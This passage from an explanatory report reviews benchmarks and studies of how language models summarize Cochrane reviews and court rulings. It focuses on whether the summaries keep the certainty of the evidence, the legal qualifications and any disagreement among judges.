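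A rough calculation also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If the same share applied to these conferences, and those abstracts would otherwise have had an average number of hedges, removing every one of them would lower the overall rate by 22.5%. This is slightly less than the observed fall and much less than the fall at NeurIPS. Either researchers at these conferences used AI much more than computer scientists in general, which is quite possible, or something else contributed.

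A test that compares a summary with the paper's abstract can't detect a hedge that was already missing from the abstract. A consistency check by Jang and colleagues has a similar limitation. They had each of five models write an abstract and a one-sentence summary of the same paper, then used an entailment model to compare the two. The abstract entailed the sentence in 89 to 95% of cases and contradicted it in at most 0.4%. But the same model wrote both texts, so if it had dropped a "may" from each, the check would still have counted them as consistent.

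## Testing summaries of uncertain or conflicting evidence

A systematic review often combines studies whose results differ. A faithful summary of the review has to give the direction and size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. If the studies disagree, it also has to mention the disagreement and any reason the reviewers found for it.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two trials with a total of 168,540 participants compared two doses of the vaccine Shanchol with placebo over two years. Vaccinated people had 76% fewer cases of cholera in one trial and 45% fewer in the other. The combined estimate was a 64% reduction, with a confidence interval from 19% to 84%, and the reviewers rated the certainty as moderate.

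A good summary would be "Two doses of Shanchol probably reduce cholera cases by about 64% over two years, although one trial found a much larger reduction than the other." A model should not invent a reason for the disagreement, because the review's main results don't give one.

The review uses the word "reduces" for its results at one, two and five years, and gives the certainty of each in brackets (high, moderate and high). A model can easily drop the brackets when it shortens the text, and the two-year result then appears as certain as the other two.

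### No difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data

Reviews often fail to find an effect, and the reason matters. The table shows three made-up findings about whether a drug changes the risk of falling. A relative risk of 1.00 means falls were equally common with and without the drug.

| Finding | Evidence | Accurate summary |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | Large trials; relative risk 1.00, interval 0.97 to 1.03; high certainty | The drug makes little or no difference to falls |
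| Uncertain effect | Small, flawed trials; relative risk 1.00, interval 0.60 to 1.67; very low certainty | The evidence is very uncertain about the drug's effect on falls |
| Insufficient data | No trial counted falls | No trial measured falls |

The first two findings have the same relative risk, but only the large, sound trials rule out an important effect. The small trials are compatible with anything from 40% fewer falls to 67% more. A doctor could use the large trials, but not the small ones, to reassure a frail patient.

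A summary can easily hide the difference between the three rows. "There is no evidence that the drug affects falls" fits all of them, so readers can't tell which one applies. "No significant difference" is only slightly better, because it fits both the large trials and the small ones.

### MedEvidence

Polzak and colleagues built a test called MedEvidence to find out whether language models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers when given the same studies. Three annotators took 284 findings from the abstracts of 100 Cochrane reviews and turned each into a question about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models received the studies behind the finding but not the review. Of the 329 studies, 114 had free full text, and the models saw only the abstracts of the rest.

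Each model generated reasoning and then one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the one the annotators had taken from the review.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the test doesn't show which is better. Models trained specifically on medical texts did no better than the general models they were based on, and usually did worse. All the models failed on 53 of the questions.

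On average, the models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Polzak and colleagues looked separately at the models with more than 40% accuracy because weaker ones often gave no valid answer. These better models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and regularly confused it with "no difference".

Every model wrongly answered a question about pupils and staff who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case at school. It asked whether infections were more or less common if contacts took daily tests and kept attending than if they isolated for ten days. The reviewers considered the effect uncertain. Test results for staff were missing from many schools, and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It quoted a ratio of 0.96 with an interval of 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with a quarter fewer infections or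 about a fifth more. It had the full article but did not mention the missing data. Its figures also covered only infections with symptoms, while the question was about all infections.

The models also made the opposite mistake, reporting uncertainty where the reviewers had reached a conclusion. One question asked whether a surgical drain changes how often patients develop lymphocysts (pockets of lymph fluid). DeepSeek V3 pointed to an apparent conflict between two trials and answered "uncertain effect". The correct answer was "no difference", because the reviewers had combined the trials and found no significant difference overall. This error is more forgivable, since a non-significant result does not establish that a drain makes no difference.

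#### When the studies disagree with the review

DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every study, taken alone, pointed to the review's answer, and 41.21% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models struggle to judge the quality of evidence and to stay skeptical of weak results.

The two percentages exaggerate the effect of disagreement, because DeepSeek V3's own answers also determined which studies were classed as agreeing with the review. The model answered each question from one study at a time, and a study counted as agreeing if that answer was correct. Some questions rest on a single study, so a correct answer put the question in the group with full agreement and a wrong answer put it in the group with none. In the main test, DeepSeek V3 answered these questions again from the same studies and probably gave the same answers.

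In those 41.21% of cases, the model must also have had some ability to combine evidence, because it reached the right conclusion from a set of studies when it could not reach it from any single study.

Accuracy also rose with the certainty of the evidence. This trend is hard to interpret because models rarely answer "uncertain effect", and the questions with that correct answer mostly rest on weak evidence. Models might do badly on low-certainty findings only because they so rarely give that answer.

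#### Asking the models to grade the evidence

Models may not weigh the quality of studies unless instructed to, so Polzak and colleagues also tried a more detailed prompt. They instructed the model to act as a Cochrane review author, describe each study's design and participants, and grade the study using a table. The model then answered the question from its own descriptions of the studies.

Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five models that had done worst with the basic prompt improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%.

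This is good evidence against that prompt, but weaker evidence against asking for grades in general. The table ranks studies mainly by type, with randomized trials near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. It does not cover missing data, which was one of the reviewers' two objections in the school example. The models also worked from descriptions instead of the original studies, so they may have lacked some of the numbers they needed. A prompt that went through GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating might work better, but Polzak and colleagues did not test one.

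#### What a multiple-choice test can show

A model that picks "no difference" when the reviewers were uncertain has misread the evidence, and its written summary would probably be wrong too. Scoring is also simple because there is only one right answer and no need for a model judge. But the annotators' rules show that the five answers are too coarse to test whether a summary keeps qualifications.

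| The reviewers' conclusion | Correct answer in MedEvidence |
|---|---|
| The treatment reduces the outcome | Lower |
| The treatment may reduce the outcome | Lower |
| There was no significant difference | No difference |
| The effect is too uncertain to judge | Uncertain effect |
| No study had enough data to analyze | Insufficient data |
| The treatment reduced the outcome, but the evidence is very uncertain | None; the annotators discarded the question |

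"Reduces" and "may reduce" have the same correct answer, although they are two levels of certainty apart under the GRADE convention, so a model could drop every "may" without losing points. The annotators also discarded findings like "The drug reduced pain. The certainty of this evidence is very low," which are the easiest for a summary to overstate.

The list of answers also includes "uncertain effect" as an option. A request for a summary doesn't list that option, so a model might express uncertainty even less often in ordinary use. But a summary can include details that a single choice leaves out. DeepSeek V3's explanation in the school example included the confidence interval, which could have shown a reader trained in statistics that the result was inconclusive.

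### Tests of newer models

All 24 models in MedEvidence date from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on questions drawn from systematic reviews. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4o-mini by only 2 to 6%, and both models were weaker at classifying the quality of evidence and at detecting discrepancies.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had AI systems write full conclusions instead of choosing from a list. Their test, SciConBench, had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026, each based on a Cochrane review. The systems searched the web for evidence, while a filter hid the review. A program then split the system's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts and compared them:

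precision = share of the system's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

recall = share of the reviewers' facts that appear in the system's conclusion

If a system states ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts two, its precision is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The F1 score combines precision and recall as it does for ROUGE.

The best of eight systems had an F1 of 0.337. Jung and colleagues also tested consumer tools such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors. These tools could find the reviews but scored only 0.361 to 0.522, and some of their conclusions contradicted the reviewers'.

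A system can score low without misreporting certainty. If it searches for its own evidence, for example, it may have missed important studies. The certainty of the evidence is also only one of several facts scored, so leaving it out lowers the score only slightly.

#### EvidenceAgentBench

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, November 2026) scores certainty separately. Its 65 questions are based on 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four AI agents, built on models with downloadable weights, searched the medical literature and answered each question three times. In this part of the test, they could find and read the review behind each question. A model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria.

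An answer meets one criterion if it gives a GRADE rating within one level of the reviewers' rating. It meets another if its wording of the result matches the reviewers' exact rating. The table shows how often the agents failed the wording criterion.

| Reviewers' rating | Wording required | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement | 10% |
| Moderate | "Probably" or "likely" | 29% |
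| Low | "May" or "might" | 48% |
| Very low | "Very uncertain" | 5% |

Only 2 to 4% of answers, depending on the agent, missed the rating by more than one level. Wording was the most common failure for every agent. In 92% of the answers with the wrong wording, the agent had given an acceptable rating but described the effect in words that did not fit the reviewers' rating. The agents supplied the rating that the instructions asked for, but someone who read only the main conclusion would often get an overstated result.

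Agents that had read the review still worded the result too strongly in 114 of 639 answers (18%). Across the whole study, many of the overstatements were unqualified claims that a treatment makes "little or no difference". Gumus leaves it to a panel of doctors to decide whether these should count as errors. They should under the GRADE wording, because the standard phrase for a low-certainty null result is "may make little or no difference".

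Most of this does not show in the overall scores. The wording criterion is worth one point out of 10 to 12, so an answer that fails only on wording scores at least 90%. A separate penalty for overclaiming applied to at most 1% of answers.

The results for very low certainty look much better than MedEvidence's results for "uncertain effect", probably because the agents could usually read the reviewers' verdict, while the models in MedEvidence had to work it out from the studies. Repeating "very uncertain" is easier than noticing a gap in the evidence, such as many schools having no test results for staff.

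Gumus also ran 40 of the questions with the review hidden and the search limited to studies available when the reviewers searched. Average scores, which had ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, fell to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because many agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. In a sample of 28 answers, chosen to include many low-scoring ones, 9 mainly overstated the evidence and 11 mainly understated it.

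In one of the overstated answers, the agent reported high-certainty evidence of little or no difference, although the reviewers had found the effect very uncertain. Later in the same answer, the agent described the certainty as low to very low. The judge accepted the later statement, and the answer passed with a score of 0.75.

These results are provisional. Gumus drafted the criteria alone except for help from an AI system, and doctors have not yet graded any answers. The first judge failed 26.3% of the answers on wording and a judge from another model family failed 27.7%, so the finding about wording does not depend on one judge. But the test included none of the leading commercial models.

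#### When the model has the reviewers' results

*MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to ordinary summarizing. It gave 20 models the structured abstracts of 108 Cochrane reviews on mental health and asked for a summary of the main results. Psychiatrists had listed the points each summary should make about the direction, size and certainty of the findings. The score is the share of those points the summary covered.

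Many models did well, including Qwen2.5-72B (96%), DeepSeek V3 (93%) and GPT-4o (91%). Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at 63%. It also broadened the most conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's study of single papers.

DeepSeek V3 scored 62.4% on MedEvidence. This score and the 93% measure different things, but the gap suggests that models are better at reporting a reviewer's judgment than at making their own. The 93% score combines certainty with direction and size, so a model could miss many of the certainty points and still score above 90%. It also does not account for unsupported claims that the model added.

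### Evidence strength inside a model

Models might overstate weak evidence because they cannot distinguish it from strong evidence, or because they can but their output does not reflect the difference. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tried to separate these explanations in a June 2026 experiment, reported in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*.

When a language model processes a sentence, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and calculates its output from them. A probe is a simple program used to predict a property of the sentence from those numbers. If the predictions are accurate, the numbers contain information about that property, whether or not the model uses it.

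Tayebi Arasteh collected 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four grades for the strength of its evidence. He tested 22 models with downloadable weights in three steps:

1. Give the model a claim and record the numbers at the claim's last word or word fragment.
2. Train a probe on 14,425 of the claims to predict the grade from the numbers, then test it on 3,093 others.
3. Separately, ask the model to rate the strength of evidence for each test claim as high, moderate, low or very low.

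The probes were right about 47% of the time and the models' stated grades about 22%. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that they do not express. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but another useful comparison is always answering "low", which would be right about 49% of the time because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade.

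| Method | Claims graded correctly |
|---|---|
| Probe (median of 22 models) | 47.0% |
| Model's stated grade, no examples (median of 16 models) | 22.2% |
| Model's stated grade, eight examples (median of 15 models) | 21.8% |
| Random guess | 25% |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% |

A program that always answered "low" would have beaten the typical probe, but the study excluded any model that gave the same grade more than 80% of the time.

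Other measures show that the probes did detect some information about the grades. The AUROC here is roughly the chance that, when a probe scores claims for a particular grade, a claim with that grade scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50%, and the median probe reached 71.8%. The probes' scores also tended to rise with the true grades (a rank correlation of 0.34), while the models' stated grades had almost no relation to them (−0.03).

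The probes mostly detected vocabulary. A program that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9%, and adding a language model's internal numbers did not improve it for any of the 22 models. When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on claims from two grading systems and tested them on a third, the AUROC fell to 52.0%, about the same as guessing. Changing the internal numbers in the direction associated with stronger evidence affected the certainty a model expressed no more than changing them in a random direction.

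The grades also make the comparison unfair to the models. About 96% of them came from a database of trials. Tayebi Arasteh sorted the trials' risk-of-bias scores into three bands, from moderate for the best trials to very low for the worst. The probes were trained on thousands of examples of these bands, while the models were given eight at most. The models were also given only a trial's findings, not how the researchers ran it.

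The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that models understand how strong evidence is but fail to mention it. The probes may have learned which words tend to appear in weaker trials, and the models may never have connected those words with a grade. The result is also hard to apply to summaries, because a model that summarizes a review can usually read the rating in the text. A team that wants a rating in the summary should include the reviewers' rating in the text it gives the model, rather than ask the model to grade a claim from its wording.

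### Summaries for the public

Cochrane publishes a plain-language summary with each review for readers without medical training. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared the published summaries of 18 recent reviews with new ones that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the abstracts. Their long prompt followed Cochrane's guidance, and they had revised it several times because early versions led the model to leave things out or change their meaning.

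Two Cochrane editors and two laypeople assessed each of the 36 summaries without knowing who had written it. ChatGPT's summaries had higher median ratings than the human ones for information (9 against 8 out of 10), readability (10 against 8) and level of detail (9 against 8). The assessors considered 64% of ChatGPT's summaries good enough to publish with the review, compared with 36% of the human ones.

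The trial did not measure whether the summaries preserved the certainty of the evidence. Only the editors used a ten-item checklist, and its closest item was whether a summary sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence. The editors judged that ChatGPT's summaries did so in 23 of 36 assessments (64%) and the human ones in 13 of 36 (36%). A summary could pass with a general warning about small studies even if the reviewers' "may reduce" had become "reduces".

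The difference on that item is also less certain than its p-value of 0.018 implies, because the 36 assessments in each group were not independent. They covered only 18 summaries, each assessed twice. Both editors also co-wrote the study. But if the human summaries really fail this often, they are a poor standard for judging a model's summaries, because a model could match them and still leave out most of the limitations.

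#### Conclusive, inconclusive or unclear

A program that recognizes how certain a summary sounds could help with checking. Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, tested whether models can sort these summaries into three classes:

- Conclusive: evidence of moderate or high quality shows that a treatment works, does not work or causes harm, or that two treatments are equally good.
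- Inconclusive: the evidence points to one of these results, but it is of low quality or does not settle the question.
- Unclear: the summary draws no clear conclusion, or the reviewers found no eligible studies.

A finding of no difference can therefore be conclusive, which distinguishes it from an uncertain effect. But the unclear class includes both summaries that accurately report a lack of studies and summaries that wrongly omit a clear conclusion the reviewers reached.

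The researchers tested three models on 213 recent summaries that experts had classified by hand. GPT-4o, which received only the definitions, produced labels that matched the experts' on 74.2% of the summaries. Two smaller models, trained on older summaries, matched on 34.3% and 44.1%. Labeling every summary "inconclusive" would have matched on 51.6%. The kappa for agreement between GPT-4o and the experts' final labels was 0.57, the same as between the experts themselves. Phrases such as "may help" and "probably works" caused some of the difficulty.

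This study also did not measure whether the summaries preserved certainty, because it classified them without comparing them with the reviews. Researchers could use GPT-4o to classify each review and its summary separately, then look for mismatches. If each label independently had a 74% chance of being right, both would be right only about 55% of the time, so many mismatches would be false alarms. The method would also miss a change from "probably reduces" to "reduces", because moderate and high certainty both count as conclusive.

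## Testing summaries of court rulings

Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of each finding, and a model can copy that rating into its summary. Judges give no such rating, so a reader has to work out the limits of a ruling from the facts, the orders to the lower court and the list of judges who joined each part.

Suppose a tenant moves to a hotel after the heating fails, sues the landlord for the bill and loses. An appeals court reverses the decision 2 to 1. It holds that a landlord who ignores written notice of broken heating can be liable for hotel costs, and it sends the case back for a trial on whether this landlord received the notice. A usable summary has to include the split vote, the requirement of written notice, the limit to hotel costs for broken heating, the fact that liability is possible rather than automatic, and the question left for trial.

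| What to keep | In this ruling | What readers may believe without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The tenant won the appeal | The landlord's earlier win still stands |
| Holding | A landlord can be liable for hotel costs | The ruling settles only this dispute |
| Facts and conditions | The heating was broken, and liability depends on ignored written notice | Any complaint about repairs is enough |
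| Procedural stage | A trial must still decide whether the landlord received the notice | The landlord has to pay |
| Votes | One of the three judges disagreed | The court was unanimous |

"Court makes landlord pay tenant's hotel bill" is short and clear, but no court has ordered the landlord to pay anything.

When researchers who test legal summaries list what a summary should cover, they tend to leave out how many judges agreed. For example, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025), in *CaseSumm*, expect an official summary of a US Supreme Court ruling to cover the facts, the history of the case, the legal question and the answer. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test, a summary should cover the statutes and precedents, the factual findings and the reasoning that leads to the holding.

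### Law students rank summaries of Supreme Court opinions

CaseSumm contains about 25,600 Supreme Court opinions from 1815 to 2019, each with its syllabus. A lawyer employed by the Court writes the syllabus and the justices approve it, so it is an unusually authoritative reference summary.

Heddaya and colleagues limited their experiment to the 6,683 cases whose syllabus has a section marked "Held:", because these syllabuses are more thorough. They used 622 of the cases as a test set and most of the others to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write in the style of a syllabus. They also had GPT-4 Turbo and the original Mistral summarize the test cases. For comparison, they collected summaries written by people for Oyez, a free website, and Westlaw, a commercial research service.

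For each kind of summary, the table gives the average length and the F1 scores against the official syllabuses, which averaged 750 words. The Westlaw scores cover only 156 cases.

| Summary | Words | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained on syllabuses | 447 | 26.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 21.9 | 64.6 |
| Oyez | 332 | 22.1 | 62.9 |
| Westlaw | 142 | 17.0 | 59.9 |
| Mistral, original | 126 | 11.8 | 54.0 |

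The trained Mistral scored highest on both measures, but law students preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Heddaya and colleagues paid second- and third-year students to read opinions and rank five summaries of each: the syllabus and those from GPT-4 Turbo, the trained Mistral, Oyez and Westlaw. The students didn't know where each summary came from. They ranked the summaries on whether they included everything relevant, left out what was irrelevant, were clear, and read like the work of a well-trained lawyer. They also counted factual errors. In total, the students completed 57 readings of 33 cases.

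GPT-4 Turbo ranked highest most often and did especially well on clarity. The trained Mistral roughly matched the official syllabuses on everything except errors. Westlaw's summaries ranked below average for completeness, clarity and style. The syllabuses were more accurate than the models' summaries but did no better on any of the four rankings.

Some of GPT-4 Turbo's lead on clarity may come from its instructions to write for an educated general audience. Syllabuses are more than twice as long as its summaries and are read mainly by lawyers. The rankings are also relative, so one summary of a case would still come first even if all five omitted the same condition.

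#### Why the automatic scores disagreed

Heddaya and colleagues measured how well each automatic score predicted the students' rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.57 with completeness and 0.47 with style, but only 0.04 with clarity. Its correlation with leaving out irrelevant material was −0.26, so summaries with higher scores tended to include more of it. A longer summary has more chances to repeat words from the syllabus, whether or not they matter, and the Mistral model trained to imitate syllabuses also produced the longest summaries.

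A model judge did no better overall. It predicted clarity somewhat better than ROUGE, with a correlation of up to 0.28, but was usually worse at predicting completeness. None of these measures is a sound basis for choosing a model for legal summaries.

#### Factual errors

Students found at least one factual error in about 20% of the trained Mistral's summaries. One described a law school applicant as Black when the opinion strongly implied that he was white. Another reported that a trial court had struck down the Texas death penalty scheme, when the court had rejected all of the prisoner's arguments.

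GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate as Oyez and the syllabuses, but one of its errors dropped a legal qualification. In a 1974 case about a man convicted for how he displayed a flag, the Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the state had a valid interest in preserving the flag as an "unalloyed symbol" of the nation. It still ruled for the man, because the law was unconstitutional as applied to his conduct. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the Court "rejected" the state's interest.

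When a court assumes a point for the sake of argument, it leaves that point undecided, and another state can argue it in a later case. GPT-4 Turbo's summary presented the open question as decided against the states. Checking who won would not reveal the mistake, because the man won either way.

#### Divided rulings are missing from the data

Heddaya and colleagues removed all concurring and dissenting opinions from CaseSumm because a syllabus is meant to summarize the majority opinion, so the models never saw the arguments of the justices who disagreed. A summary that presented a 5 to 4 ruling as though nobody had objected would lose no marks for omitting those arguments. CaseSumm therefore cannot test whether summaries keep disagreements between judges.

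A German dataset has a similar gap. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) used 5,081 civil cases from the Federal Court of Justice and removed the part of each judgment that recaps the lower court's decision. That makes sense for generating the guiding principles of each judgment, which was its purpose. But without the recap, it is hard to test whether a model reports which parts of the lower court's decision survived the appeal.

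Famous rulings are also a problem for testing because the model may have been trained on them. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) changed the names of people and organizations in its cases because language models were almost certainly trained on published federal opinions. GPT-4 Turbo may likewise have been trained on many of CaseSumm's opinions, along with their syllabuses and years of commentary, so it could do worse on a new ruling.

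### TriBench-Ko and the Korean mortgage case

TriBench-Ko tests whether models can recognize a bad summary. In each of its 1,414 items, a model reads a legal text and a statement about it, then answers yes or no. The items cover four tasks: summarizing rulings, finding precedents, identifying legal issues and analyzing evidence. One annotator drafted the items from real Korean decisions, and three lawyers checked the answers.

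Each item targets one of eight risks, in four categories:

- inaccuracy: invented content, omission, or misapplied statutes
- bias: answers that change with a person's gender, nationality or social status, or that give way to a leading question
- inconsistency: answers that change with the wording of the prompt, or when the same prompt is repeated
- overreach: acting as the judge instead of assisting one

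To create an omission item, the researchers took a correct answer and removed one or more legally essential elements. They tested 13 models, and the table gives scores for six of them on all four tasks.

| Model | All risks | Invented content | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.835 | 0.933 | 0.533 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.781 | 0.883 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.771 | 0.889 | 0.470 |
| KT Midm 2.0 | 0.728 | 0.833 | 0.614 |
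| GPT-4o | 0.715 | 0.843 | 0.487 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.331 |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". If half the correct answers are "yes", random guessing scores about 0.50, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.33. GPT-5.4 was excellent at rejecting invented content but barely better than guessing at noticing omissions. KT Midm, a Korean model, did best on omissions by a small margin.

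The gap is just as clear for summaries alone. On average, the 13 models correctly judged 86.3% of the items on invented content and 60.0% of those on omission. Always giving the more common answer would have been correct for 58.2% of each type. The omission items for summaries come from only 11 rulings, so the exact figure is uncertain. But Fox and colleagues found the same weakness when different models judged medical notes in a different language.

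#### A summary with the right result

One of the rulings illustrates such an omission. In 2002, the Supreme Court of Korea considered a mortgage signed by a person who had had a low IQ since childhood, had no regular schooling and depended on family. The Court held that the contract was void because the signer lacked the capacity to make the decision. It rejected the lower court's contrary reasoning and sent the case back.

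Qwen3.5-9B accepted a candidate summary that correctly reported that a contract was void for lack of capacity. The summary left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's rebuttal of it, and a note that the plaintiff's court filing was still valid.

A lawyer with a similar case probably needs the rebuttal most. The Court explained why signing in person did not prove that the signer understood the contract, and why the assessment of the signer's abilities was reliable. A bank's lawyer who read only the candidate summary could still argue that signing in person settles the matter.

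TriBench-Ko gives two more examples from this case. A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court affirmed the lower court and treated capacity as a fixed IQ threshold. That answer reveals little about how the model reads a ruling, because it answered "yes" to every item in the test. GPT-4o accepted a summary which argued that the contract should have been voidable (valid until someone cancels it) instead of void. The summary replaced the Court's view with the writer's opinion, which a reader would mistake for law.

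#### Judging a summary and writing one

The models in TriBench-Ko checked summaries but did not write any, so their scores show how far a team can trust them to check a summary, not how often their own summaries leave things out. A model could miss omissions in other summaries and still include the rebuttal in its own, since it works from the ruling and only has to decide what to include. It could also identify an omission when asked but make the same one in its own summary.

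The wording of the question may also have lowered the scores. TriBench-Ko's printed prompts for the mortgage case ask whether a summary is accurate. A summary can be accurate but incomplete, so if the omission items used the same question, "yes" was a reasonable answer. Asking "Does this summary leave out anything that a judge would need?" might raise the scores, although a similar change helped very little in the medical tests.

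### Summaries written for one side

Lawyers often want a summary that serves their client. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tests how much giving a model a role in the prompt changes which facts and reasoning it includes. The study used 200 German-language rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half on criminal law and half on private law. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B each summarized every ruling four times: as a judge, as a lawyer for each side (in criminal cases, a prosecutor and a defense attorney), and with no role.

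The prompt for judges called for impartiality, and the one for prosecutors called for evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. The prompt for defense attorneys called for a summary of the arguments that would help their client, with answers to likely counterarguments. A one-sided result from the defense prompt shows that the model followed instructions, so the useful question is how large the effect is.

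Cho and colleagues measured the effect in four steps:

1. A model lists the relevant facts in the ruling and, separately, the pieces of legal reasoning.
2. It labels each one as favorable, unfavorable or neutral for the defendant (or, in private law, for the party in the plaintiff's position).
3. A model checks whether each one appears in the summary.
4. The share of unfavorable items included is subtracted from the share of favorable items included.

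A summary that contains 6 of 10 favorable facts and 5 of 10 unfavorable ones scores 60 − 50 = +10 percentage points. The table gives the average scores for criminal cases, with GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model as alternative graders. Swissblawg is a law blog with summaries written by experts.

| Summary | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
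| Defense attorney | +1.2 | +4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 | +1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Judge | +2.6 | +3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| No role | +4.7 | +4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Swissblawg | +1.2 | +4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

The facts in defense summaries favored the defendant by only 1 or 2 points more than those in prosecution summaries. If a ruling contains 20 favorable and 20 unfavorable facts, even the defense attorney's higher score of 4.1 points amounts to less than one extra favorable fact. Summaries written with no role favored the defendant more, and the experts' blog had the same scores as the defense attorney. These figures give little support to Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the models chose facts to suit their role.

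The shift in reasoning is larger, about 7 points between defense and prosecution. But the scores varied by about 5 to 7 points depending on which models were used, so this difference is uncertain too. In private law, the two graders disagreed about which side's summaries contained more reasoning favorable to the plaintiff.

All the scores for reasoning are negative, but this does not mean that all the summaries were unfair to defendants. The prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases, and when a court rules against a defendant, its reasons are mostly unfavorable to the defendant. A good summary has to include those reasons.

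Summaries written as a lawyer contained fewer of the ruling's facts than those written as a judge or with no role. Shorter length does not explain this, because o1's defense summaries averaged 670 words, while its summaries with no role averaged 337.

#### Agreement with human judgments

Three people with Swiss legal training assessed 90 of the summaries, covering ten rulings. They also found fewer facts in the lawyers' summaries. They judged every defense summary by o1 favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries.

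That difference is far bigger than the difference in inclusion scores, perhaps because favorability depends on more than which facts appear. A defense summary can mention a damaging fact to explain it away, and the automatic check will mark the fact as included. A test of qualifications would have the same weakness. A summary might mention a condition and then argue that it hardly matters, so a reviewer should mark that condition as weakened instead of kept.

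The human judgments are uncertain. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) on whether a summary favored one side was 0.47 for criminal cases and 0.28 for private law. The three raters' averaged scores for how well summaries covered facts and reasoning had reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The 95% intervals for both reliabilities extended below zero, so ten rulings were too few to establish that the raters agreed on coverage at all.

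#### A missed deadline

Cho and colleagues print several summaries of one criminal ruling, so readers can check whether they keep its qualifications. Switzerland deported a man in 2006 for overstaying his residence permit. The authorities later sentenced him to 30 days in prison and notified him only by publishing the order in an official gazette. When he returned in 2011, the police arrested him. He asked for a new chance to object to the order, and the Federal Supreme Court refused because he should have expected a decision and arranged to hear about it.

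The ruling contains two limits that are easy to miss. The Court accepted that the authorities could have told the man to provide an address, and that this would have been desirable. It also declined to consider whether the authorities should have issued the order or whether they had notified him properly, because those questions were outside the case.

| Qualification | Swissblawg | o1, no role | Llama, no role | o1 as judge |
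|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authorities could have told him to give an address | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The Court did not decide whether the order or the notification was proper | Reversed | Weakened | Lost | Lost |

The experts' blog quotes the Court's concession in full, but it also reports that the Court found the notification proper, a question the Court had declined to decide. The o1 summary with no role correctly notes that objections to the order itself were not relevant in this case, but omits the objection to the notification.

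This is only one ruling, but it is a reason to be cautious about reference summaries. In a preliminary test, Cho and colleagues had a model score the bias of o1's summaries from 0 to 10 by counting legal points that appeared in the Swissblawg summary but not in o1's. A summary could therefore have been scored as more biased for correctly leaving out the claim about proper notification. Summaries written in the role of an impartial judge averaged about 6.5, and those written in lawyers' roles other than prosecutor averaged only about half a point more, so the score seems to have mainly measured how much a summary differed from the blog's.

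### Does the authority support the claim?

A lawyer who reads a summary usually wants to use the ruling for something, such as advising a client. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of legal AI should therefore ask whether the law licenses each important claim. They call this relation legal warrant. A claim has warrant if its source meets five conditions:

- it exists
- it supports the claim
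- it applies to the place, court and situation in question
- it is still current
- it has the legal status that the answer gives it

In the main example, a person who lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites a real rule about appeals in civil cases that sets a 30-day limit. But the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would pass a check that the citation exists and a check that the cited text contains the number 30.

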